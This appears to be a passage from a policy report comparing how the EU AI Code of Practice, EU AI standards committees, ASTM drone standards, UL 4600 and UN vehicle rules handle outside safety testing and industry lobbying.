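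Drafters may need to ask an engineer whether a test is practical, which is a good reason to consult developers but a weaker reason for not giving other people the same opportunity. A rights group had to compete for attention with hundreds of other participants, while a developer could discuss its objections with the drafters directly. After the second draft, Küsters (2025) warned in *Next Steps in Addressing Systemic AI Risk* of procedural hurdles to involving a wider range of people. The Commission planned extra workshops with civil society and with companies that use the models, according to *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, but only one drafting round remained by then.

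Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence on politics, concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process. They also accused the companies of lobbying the Commission to weaken the code, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*.

The Commission's timetable supports the claim about access, and the companies' position papers confirm that they wanted weaker requirements. But the campaigners published their study before the final text came out, so it could not show how much the companies gained. The successive drafts are better evidence of that.

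### Four versions of the requirement

The rules on outside testing apply only to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, but does not clearly require anyone outside the company to do so. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* pointed out that the first draft of the code went further than the Act.

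| Text | Outside testing before release | What exempts the developer | Change from the previous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | No specific exemption | Not applicable |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Outside assessment of certain risks only | Evidence that the model adds no risk beyond models already on the EU market, if the developer has the expertise to assess it; or no qualified assessor available | Looser |
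| Third draft, March 2025 | Outside risk assessment, including tests of the model | The model is "sufficiently safe" | Stricter |
| Final text, July 2025 | Outside tests of the model for each systemic risk | The model is as safe as an accepted earlier one, or no qualified evaluator is available | Looser in scope, because testers need not assess the overall risk |

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), suggested the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as testers but left the most difficult questions open. The drafters asked readers what would make an evaluator appropriate, when outside testing might be unnecessary or even counterproductive, and how to allow for the small number of organisations that could do the work. It is therefore hard to say how much testing the first draft would have produced.

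The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was more precise but covered fewer cases. It would have required outside assessment of a risk only if the developer could not show that its model was no riskier than those already on the EU market, or lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. This left a considerable loophole, because a company could wait for a competitor to release an equally capable model and then argue that its own added no risk, even if no outsider had tested the competitor's model.

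The drafters explained the change in a note. Some participants had wanted stricter requirements, while others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Developers in particular said that there were too few established assessors and that the work could be unnecessary and onerous, and they feared it would turn into "a de facto pre-approval regime". The drafters responded by limiting when the requirement applied and making clear that a developer could reject an assessor's recommendations, as long as it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office.

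This is direct evidence that companies' objections weakened the text, even though no company was among the drafters. For the drone committees, it is usually much harder to trace the final wording to a company's request.

The companies lost this gain less than three months later, when the third draft made outside assessment the default again, "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". A separate document set out the conditions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches AI and society, welcomed the change because developers would find it harder to exempt themselves, but it thought the safeguards as a whole had become "considerably diluted" since the first draft.

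The final text kept outside testing as the default but limited outsiders to model evaluations. Under the third draft, they would have carried out "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations". An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help a beginner plan a cyberattack. A risk assessment also considers how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and whether it is acceptable, which the developer now judges itself.

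### What outside testers can see

Under the final text, an outside evaluator needs expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and good information security. Evaluators who see commercial secrets must agree to protect them. The second draft's list of qualifications also included safeguards for independence, such as contract terms that guarantee impartiality and policies on conflicts of interest. The final list omits them, although evaluators must still be "independent" and "external".

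The second draft also gave the AI Office a larger part in choosing assessors. The Office could do the assessments itself or recognise other organisations as qualified. In the final text, the developer appoints the evaluators and explains its choice to the AI Office in its report. An evaluator that hopes for repeat business may therefore have a reason not to be too critical.

The provisions on access are much stronger. Evaluators must have "adequate" access, which may include the model's internal calculations, its raw outputs and the reasoning it writes out before it answers. It may also include the version with the fewest safety measures, which matters because a model that refuses to answer questions about weapons may still be able to answer them. Someone who gets around the refusals could obtain the answers, and a tester who sees only the public version might not discover that the model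 can give them.

The developer must also give evaluators enough time, computing power and technical support. Under the code, 20 working days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Without the evaluators' permission, the developer may not store or analyse what they typed or how the model responded. This makes it harder for the developer to train a model to pass a particular test without also making it safer.

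After release, developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety measures. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 working days. The second draft suggested a 60-day notice period as possible good practice, so the final text is probably a little stricter on this point.

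Developers publish criteria for choosing evaluators and do not have to give access to everyone who asks. They may allow fewer people to test model versions with fewer safeguards. Some selection is necessary because those versions could be dangerous if misused. But the criteria could also exclude a critical but competent researcher, so the AI Office would need to check how companies apply them.

### Two ways to avoid outside testing

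The more important exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It works like this:

1. The developer picks a reference model. This model must either have been on the market before the safety chapter came out or have completed the code's full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The developer must know enough about how it works, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.
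2. The developer looks for new ways in which its own model could cause the harm in question. It may not use the exemption if it can reasonably foresee a materially different one.
3. It compares the two models on relevant benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The new model must not score higher, except for negligible differences or small improvements that do not materially increase the risk.
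4. It checks for other known differences, such as weaker safeguards, that could make the new model more dangerous.

A company that releases a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could often use this exemption. It would be harder to use for a new flagship model, because flagships are usually more capable than earlier ones. But the exemption applies to each risk separately, so a flagship that was much better at writing software but no better at biology might need outside tests for cyberattacks and not for biological weapons.

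The final text mostly closes the loophole in the second draft, because a developer rarely knows enough about a competitor's closed model to use it as the reference. But models already on the market in July 2025 can qualify as references without having gone through the code's assessment. If one of them was more dangerous than its developer realised, later models could avoid outside testing by comparison with it.

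The other exemption applies if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must start looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and promptly notify any evaluators it finds. If it still cannot find a qualified one, it must account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough.

This is understandable while there are few qualified testers. But a search could also fail because the company offered too little money or difficult contract terms. The AI Office therefore needs to know what the company offered and how long the call was open.

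### The developer still makes the decision

The outside evaluators cannot block a release. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, applies them and promises not to release a model that fails. It must explain in its report whether and how the evaluators' findings affected its decision. On the scale used for the other cases, this arrangement falls between self-certification and independent testing, because outsiders evaluate the model but the developer decides whether it passes.

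The AI Office gets little time to intervene. Under the first draft, it would have received a developer's safety report before the model's release. Developers worried that this implied they needed approval, so the second draft moved the deadline to the day of release and only encouraged companies to send the report two weeks earlier. The final text keeps that deadline but allows a delay of up to 15 working days if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report.

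The companies clearly got what they wanted on timing. The AI Office can still act after a release, but by then many people may be using the model. If the developer has let anyone download it, nobody can recall every copy.

The public sees less than the AI Office does. Developers told the drafters that publishing full safety reports was too burdensome, so the second draft let them remove sensitive commercial information and publish a shorter document instead. The final text requires them to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* still considers the summaries a significant improvement, because several companies had published no safety framework at all.

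### Fewer named risks and stricter deadlines

The list of risks affects outside testing because developers must evaluate their models for every risk on it.

| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Final text | Change from first draft to final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every developer must assess | Six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | Five; automated AI research becomes part of loss of human oversight | Four; discrimination is no longer on the list | Looser |
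| Other risks | Developers may identify more | Developers must consider several further types | Developers must follow a structured process to identify more | Stricter |
| Serious incidents | Report "without undue delay" | Report "without undue delay" | First report normally due within 2 to 15 days | Stricter |
| Near misses | Report them | Encouraged to report them | Include relevant patterns when reporting a serious incident | Looser |

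The removal of discrimination is the most important change to the list. Developers must still consider it when they look for other systemic risks, but they can conclude that their model does not pose it on a large enough scale to count as one. Outside testing for discrimination is therefore no longer guaranteed, even when no exemption applies.

One argument for this change is that whether a model discriminates against job applicants depends partly on how an employer uses it, which the developer may not know. But the same is true of manipulation, which stayed on the list. A model can also have a bias that shows up in many products, and its developer may be the only company able to correct it.

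The deadlines for incident reports depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, such as damage to someone's health or property. The deadline runs from when the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

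These requirements are much more useful to a regulator than "without undue delay", which a company could interpret to suit itself. The weaker treatment of near misses is a loss, because near misses can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt.

### What companies and campaigners got

Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* and Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, both available through Germany's public register of lobbyists, show what developers wanted after the second draft. Microsoft sent its paper to the German economy ministry on 10 February 2025, according to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025). Companies could therefore lobby both the drafters and national governments, which had a part in assessing the code through the AI Board.

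| Request | Who made it | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compulsory outside risk assessments | Google | Compulsory outside tests of the model, with two exemptions | Partly granted |
| No "non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators | Microsoft | Free access for selected evaluators, including to less protected versions | Mostly refused |
| Only risks that developers can reduce in the model itself | Google | Four named risks instead of five | Partly granted |
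| Fewer or less prescriptive performance targets | Google and Microsoft | No numerical performance targets | Granted |
| No routine six-monthly reviews | Microsoft | Yearly review of the safety framework; six-monthly reports on the most capable models, with exceptions | Partly granted |
| Compulsory outside testing before release | Participants other than developers | Required unless an exemption applies | Mostly granted |
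| A broad range of risks | Ada Lovelace Institute, which criticised the narrowing | Four named risks and a search for others | Mostly refused |

Google's position on testing was less hostile than the table may suggest. It argued that compulsory third-party assessments could expose its intellectual property and create bottlenecks, but it also wrote that "independent testing should be preferred". The final text makes a similar distinction: outsiders test the model, while the developer assesses the overall risk. The drafters may have done this for their own reasons, since they also had to stay within the AI Act.

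Microsoft objected to giving outside evaluators time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request. It said developers normally gave access only to selected assessors, under strict conditions. It preferred other ways for outsiders to find faults after release, such as independent research and bug bounties (payments for reporting problems). These can reveal unexpected failures but are a poor substitute for planned tests with access to the less protected version.

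In the third draft, the drafters replaced the performance targets with revised reporting commitments. Some of the targets were bureaucratic and could have encouraged companies to focus on hitting a percentage. Others would have helped outside testers, including one that set a 30-day deadline for giving them access to released models after a formal request. The final text has no equivalent deadline.

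The companies won many arguments about paperwork, publication and timing, but outside testing remained compulsory for most new flagship models. This result does not fit the simplest form of the capture argument. The drafters had their own technical knowledge, and companies could not outvote them. They still needed companies to sign, which may help explain why they gave way on so much else.

The drafters acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints in a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but called the safety chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. Although they were judging their own work, the detailed provisions on access give the claim some support.

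Industry groups generally thought the code was still too strict. Twelve European digital associations called the third draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden that Code of Practice*. When the final text came out, the German digital association Bitkom said it was simpler than the early drafts, but complained in *EU Anforderungen KI Anbieter* (2025) about extensive, vaguely worded testing duties and too much bureaucracy. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, was more positive. It welcomed the added flexibility and the protection of trade secrets but was still unhappy with the timetable (BSA, 2025).

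Trade associations have an incentive to keep complaining even when they have done well, so their dissatisfaction is weak evidence that the code is strict. But Bitkom's point about vague wording is fair, because much depends on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate". A cautious company may do more than it needs to, while a less careful one may decide that very little is enough.

### Signatures and enforcement

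The European Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act. The Commission lists 28 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. This count overstates support for outside testing, because the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

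Google signed the code but worried that it would slow down approvals and expose trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. *Google says it will sign EU's AI code of practice* (Iyer, 2025) reports that Meta refused to sign and called the EU's approach "overreach". The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either.

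A company that does not sign the code must still comply with the AI Act, but the Act does not clearly require outside testing. A company could therefore avoid outside testing by refusing to sign, if the Commission accepts the company's own tests.

The Act's duties for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but under the law as adopted, the Commission could not fine their developers until 2 August 2026. During that first year, a company that skipped outside testing therefore risked mainly its reputation and its relationship with the AI Office. The maximum fine is now 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents and, in some circumstances, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

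In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI and invited comments until 11 March 2026, according to the Frankfurt School's *Anhang zum Positionspapier* (2026). Amending the Act would not automatically rewrite the code, because companies have to sign any update before it binds them, but it could change the legal duties that the code helps them meet.

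There is little public evidence on whether the code has led companies to use more outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers with the code's requirements. Signatures to the safety chapter cover four of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. But the comparison dates from November 2025, only four months after the final text, and at least one of the models in it, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was already on the market when the code came out.

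Some developers also gave outsiders access before the code existed, as Microsoft's paper acknowledges, so an outside test of a new model does not show that the code led to the test. The companies' reports to the AI Office would be much better evidence, because they must identify the evaluators, describe their access and explain any decision not to use them. The summaries that companies publish do not have to include this information.

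## What happens when a rule leaves the test to a standards body?

A private committee then decides most of what the test involves, such as how many trials a company must run and under what conditions. The regulator can still reject the committee's work, and the European Commission has ruled out one international standard for AI. But writing a replacement takes time, and late standards are one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI.

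### How a private document gets legal effect

Since 1985 the EU has limited many product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write many of these standards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. In 2021 they set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to write standards for AI. The European Commission described the process in its 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman:

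1. Legislators set a goal. Under the AI Act, for example, the risks that remain in a high-risk system must be "acceptable".
2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard that explains how to reach the goal.
3. Experts in the committee write a draft. The national bodies collect public comments on it and vote.
4. The Commission checks whether the finished standard covers the legal requirement. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
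5. From then on, the law presumes that a company that follows the standard meets the requirement.

National governments and the European Parliament can object after the fourth step, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

Companies may ignore the standard, but they then have to prove in some other way that they comply with the rule, so most will probably follow the standard. In practice, the committee therefore decides what a word like "acceptable" means, unless the Commission or a court disagrees.

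The FAA uses a similar method when it accepts an industry standard as a means of compliance, and the 2022 drone committee wanted the agency to do this much more often.

### Three flights in the heat

ASTM International, which had a seat on that committee, has published a standard for the flight tests that drones like the Wingcopter must pass to get a type certificate. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) covers electric drones that fly no higher than 400 feet and carry no more than 25,000 foot-pounds of energy. The drone committee later used the same energy figure as the limit for its lower class.

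The standard sets the FAA's general wording beside a minimum number of flights.

| What the FAA wants the company to show | ASTM's minimum |
|---|---|
| Flights at the lowest and highest weights | At least three flights at 105% of maximum take-off weight |
| Flights at the lowest and highest temperatures | At least three flights at these extremes |
| Flights in the strongest permitted wind, with gusts | At least one |
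| One pilot in charge of the maximum number of drones | One complete flight with all of them in the air together |
| Total loss of the radio link at critical moments | At least once each during take-off, landing and the change to and from forward flight |
| Several drones failing at once | One flight in which at least three fail, one of them in a way that needs the pilot |

The company must use at least three drones and document every in-flight failure. The FAA kept control of the pass mark, the same one Wingcopter had to meet.

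An unreliable drone could still pass. Suppose it fails on one in ten flights in extreme heat. The chance that it completes three such flights without a failure is:

0.9³ ≈ 0.73

It would therefore pass that part of the test nearly three times out of four. The minimum of one flight with a full fleet is even weaker, because a single pilot may be in charge of 20 drones. The company must also accumulate the total hours that the FAA requires, but those hours are weak evidence about extreme conditions if most of them are in mild weather.

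The engineers' test requires flying at 105% of the maximum weight, which is harder than the FAA's wording requires, so they were not simply looking for the easiest test. They also turned a vague instruction about lost radio links into something a test crew can do. How many flights are enough is a different sort of question, because more flights cost the manufacturer money and give people on the ground more assurance. Engineers can calculate how much assurance three flights provide, but not how much the public should have.

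Anyone can join ASTM for an annual fee. Under its rules, manufacturers may not hold more votes on a committee than the other members combined, but a company that buys drones and flies them commercially can count as a user, so industry can still hold a majority. ASTM sells the standard, so a resident who wants to know how a delivery drone was tested may have to pay to find out.

A company that follows the standard still has to send its results to the FAA before it can get a certificate. The number of flights a standard requires would matter more under the FAA's 2025 proposal, which would drop traditional certification.

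### A safety case for self-driving cars

UL 4600 is a standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. Underwriters Laboratories, a US safety organisation, first published it in 2020. A company that follows it writes a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. An independent assessor reviews the argument. The standard gives the company a long list of hazards to consider, but it does not prescribe a number of test miles, a driving exam or an acceptable level of risk.

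UL 4600's approach suits self-driving vehicles because nobody has agreed on a good driving test for them, and it avoids a fixed track test, which NHTSA thought would be easy to cheat on. But two companies could both follow the standard and accept very different levels of risk.

A panel of companies, public officials, academics and others votes on the text of UL 4600. Under US accreditation rules, no single interest group should normally hold more than a third of the seats on a body that writes safety standards. Anyone can read the standard online for free. In these respects it is more open than the ASTM standard or the EU's AI standards, but it has less legal force. NHTSA does not require companies to follow it, so a carmaker can ignore it without having to prove safety another way.

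### Who writes the EU's AI standards?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, tried to compile one by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then adding others it found through colleagues' posts and conference profiles. In *Bias baked in* (2025), it counted 143 people. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

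Without the consultancies, the companies' share is 38%. Consultants do not have to say publicly who pays them, so it is reasonable to show them separately, but not to assume they all spoke for large technology companies. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one representative. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

The list is also incomplete. The Commission told the campaigners that there were more than 200 experts, so they had found about 70% at most. Experts who mention the committee online may well differ from those who don't, because a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat, while a civil servant has less to gain. The campaigners saw no reason to expect a difference.

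The European Commission accepted in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry had a majority, which it called "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, the Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account, citing a questionnaire sent out in March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

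Both counts could be roughly right. Some of the "independents" may be self-employed consultants, whom the campaigners would have grouped with industry. The committee may also have changed between the two counts. The questionnaire results are on a private platform, so outsiders cannot check how many experts replied or how they described themselves.

The experts write the drafts, but the national standards bodies vote on them. A company can join the national body in every country where it has an office if it pays the fees. In France and Britain, more than half the members of the national AI committee came from industry, by the campaigners' count. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry.

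Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the consumer organisation BEUC, described an expert representing one country defending a comment by a colleague at the same company who represented another. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation leader must present the position the national body agreed on, but can help shape that position beforehand.

Smaller AI companies have complained too. In *Making digital regulation work*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) criticise unequal influence in the committees and the yearly cost of complying with the standards. Kilian is on the board of the German AI Association and runs a company that tests AI, so some of the criticism comes from within the industry.

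### What EU funding buys

The EU pays four organisations to take part in standards work on behalf of groups that could not otherwise afford it. The Commission's average annual grants are €1.37 million to ANEC, which represents consumers, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS, €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. These grants cover all their work on standards, from toys to machinery, so only part of the money goes to work on AI. The largest grant goes to Small Business Standards, which represents companies, although its members' interests often differ from Microsoft's.

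The funding has had some effect. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, which sent out the questionnaire. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

But none of the four has a vote. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 partner or liaison organisations that could comment on the draft quality management standard, while the participating countries could also vote on it.

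In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a delayed AI standard if the national bodies approved the draft at the public comment stage. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would address the comments in the next version. A consumer group could therefore identify a flaw during the comment stage, and the flawed version could still take legal effect. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported a later timetable that still included short periods for resolving comments, so the committee may not have postponed all of them.

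### Secret drafts

Outsiders also know little about how the committee reaches its decisions, because it does not publish agendas or minutes and its members may not reveal who said what. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest required the disclosure of standards that form part of EU law. The Commission maintains that the ruling applies to a standard only after it has published a reference to that standard in the Official Journal. It refuses access to earlier drafts and minutes, saying that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards.

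Corporate Europe Observatory asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that the experts would then have to declare that they had no conflict of interest, which would exclude AI companies and their knowledge. That is a poor argument, because the expert group rules exempt company delegates from declaring their interests. The Commission could ask CEN and CENELEC to publish names, employers and minutes without excluding anyone.

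The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. But two days later, her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) said she wanted the Commission to make the process more open.

### The standard that the Commission refused

Defenders of the system point out that a regulator can reject a standard, and that the Commission has done so. An unnamed expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for this subject.

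The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable, mainly because it treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is about risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the standard's definition, a company might have weighed harm to job applicants against its own profits. JTC 21 wrote a new standard, EN 18286, and used the international text only where it fitted the Act.

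There is good evidence that the Commission can check JTC 21's work. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in the committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of technical detail. For earlier standards, the Commission had used outside consultants from Ernst & Young, which also has people in JTC 21.

The Commission says it can reject a standard that does not fit the law but cannot interfere with the technical content of one that does. If a standard for recruitment software covered every legal requirement but allowed more bias than Commission officials would like, they might find it hard to object.

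CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as a standard for the quality management system of the organisation that provides the AI. It also does not test the AI system itself. The AI Act requires companies to have a quality management system, so the committee did not leave out a test it should have written here. But Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, acknowledged that standards tend to focus on process, which makes it harder to enforce a particular outcome. For example, a company could follow every step for finding bias and still sell a biased product.

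### Late standards, later duties

JTC 21 was due to deliver its standards by April 2025, and the Commission later extended the deadline to August 2026. EN 18286 was the first standard written for the Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Drafts on risk management and cybersecurity went out for comment only in May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives January 2027 as the publication date for the cybersecurity standard.

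Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start date to when the standards were ready. Legislators then amended the Act. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists late standards among the reasons, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. The duties for the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

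The postponement is understandable, since Kilian and colleagues estimate that companies need at least 12 months to put the standards into practice. But people who apply for jobs or loans must wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection, partly because a private committee was late.

Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large companies of slowing the work down on purpose, because they preferred international standards. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 did delay the start of work on quality management by more than a year, but the interviewees offered no direct evidence of a plan, and there are more ordinary explanations. The EU had never before used standards of this kind to protect fundamental rights, and the Commission asked for them before legislators had finished the Act.

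The Commission could avoid depending on the committee by writing the technical rules itself, as "common specifications". Yeung and Shaw recommend this for politically disputed digital products, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. Officials would still need engineers' advice, and companies would still lobby them, but a public authority would be responsible for the result. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to write common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

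## Do groups led by governments or independent experts ask for more testing?

Groups led by governments or independent experts often ask for more testing, but not always. The UN's vehicle forum, a German ethics commission and Britain's law reform bodies all supported official checks on self-driving vehicles before they go on sale. But European governments already approved ordinary cars before sale, so the membership of these groups only partly explains their support. In California, an academic working group favoured outside assessment of AI models without asking the state to require it. The law that followed requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to use any.

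### Who writes the UN's vehicle rules?

Only governments vote in the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), which is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe. WP.29 makes rules under two treaties. Most countries in the 1958 agreement approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The 1998 agreement also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so rules made under that agreement have to suit both systems.

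Industry has a large part in the drafting. The working group that wrote the newest rules on automated driving had six co-chairs, from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. But its four secretaries were industry and standards bodies, according to session reports on the *ADS* (2026) page of GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks the forum's documents. They included OICA, the international association of carmakers, and the American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers. A secretary has no vote but usually handles the drafts and paperwork, which can give it some influence over the text.

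The group held 11 hybrid and 24 online meetings in two years. Associations with full-time technical staff can keep up with that schedule more easily than a road safety charity. Between late January and December 2025, OICA and CLEPA, the European association of car parts suppliers, submitted 18 of the documents listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, co-wrote one with the Netherlands. But the British government submitted or co-wrote more than 20, so officials did more than comment on industry drafts. None of the US committees on drones or cars had a government member that wrote so much of the detail.

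### A numerical test for slow motorway driving

The forum adopted its first rule for a system that takes over the driving, UN Regulation 157, in June 2020, and the rule came into force in January 2021. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates without the driver's input. The original version applied only at speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour (37 miles per hour) on motorways closed to pedestrians and cyclists.

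A manufacturer needs a government's approval before it can sell the system. An approval authority, or a laboratory it has designated, checks it in several ways:

1. It audits how the manufacturer found and dealt with hazards, and whether its safety processes work.
2. It tests the car on a track in set situations, such as a blocked lane or another car cutting in.
3. It conducts or watches a drive in real traffic.
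4. After sale, the manufacturer must monitor the system and report critical incidents.

Some of the track tests have a numerical pass mark. When a slower car cuts in, for example, the automated car must avoid a collision if:

*T* > *v* ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here *T* is the time in seconds before the cars would collide at their current speeds, and *v* is the difference between those speeds in metres per second. The formula assumes that the automated car needs 0.35 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If it is travelling 10 metres per second faster than the other car, the limit is:

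10 ÷ 12 + 0.35 ≈ 1.18 seconds

That is a gap of about 12 metres. If the gap is larger and the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, a collision means the automated car has failed.

An outsider can repeat this test and get a clear answer. The United States never set a test of this kind for driving software. Carmakers and suppliers were involved in designing the tests, since CLEPA and OICA submitted a paper on test and assessment methods in April 2019, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*. A test can therefore be demanding even when industry takes part in designing it, at least if governments have already decided that they will approve the product.

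A fixed list of situations suits a system that stays in one lane at low speed, but would be much harder to write for a car that drives itself through a city.

### Safety cases instead of pass marks

On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted two sets of rules for fully automated driving. Their technical content is nearly the same. One is a Global Technical Regulation under the 1998 agreement. Twelve parties, including China, the EU and the United States, voted for it, and three abstained. The other is UN Regulation 185, under the 1958 agreement.

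UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. That was too early for Regulation 185, which had no legal force at the start of December 2026 because a United Nations (2026) legal notice dated 30 July gave countries six months to object. The regulation will fail if more than a fifth of those countries object.

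| Type of check | Regulation 157, original version | Rules adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's processes | Audit by the approval authority or its laboratory | Audit of a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life |
| Track tests | Set situations, some with numerical limits | Part of the manufacturer's evidence; officials may run further tests |
| Road tests | Drive in real traffic, conducted or watched by the laboratory | Part of the manufacturer's evidence; officials may run further tests |
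| Simulation | Supporting evidence | Part of the evidence; the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible |
| After sale | Monitoring and reports of critical incidents | Continuous monitoring, regular reports and a data recorder |
| Standard to meet | No collision in defined situations | No unreasonable risk; driving at least as safe as a competent and careful human's |

The main evidence under the new rules is a safety case, as in the private standard UL 4600, but government officials assess it. Japan's representative said when presenting the drafts in March 2026 that they relied more on the safety case, management system and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

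This approach can cover far more situations than a track test. But officials have to judge whether an argument is good enough, and two countries could judge the same car differently. In September 2026 the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no instructions for assessing them. The forum is writing guidance and has set up a workshop to help countries apply the rules consistently. Its two secretaries are OICA and the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, which have a commercial interest in more independent testing because they earn money from it.

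Reports made after vehicles are sold could eventually make the judgement more objective. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research that used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test possible warning signs, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle in front distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An authority with this data could spot risky driving before many people were hurt.

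### What carmakers proposed and opposed

The final design is close to what industry asked for. GlobalAutoRegs' *Certification of Automated Vehicles* (2021) records that in January 2021 OICA and CLEPA proposed basing approval on an audit of the manufacturer's processes and on flexible tests combining simulation, tracks and real roads. In 2022 they called for a worldwide certification scheme by the end of 2025. The Dutch co-chair of one working group agreed that regulation was needed but preferred to gain more experience from trials first.

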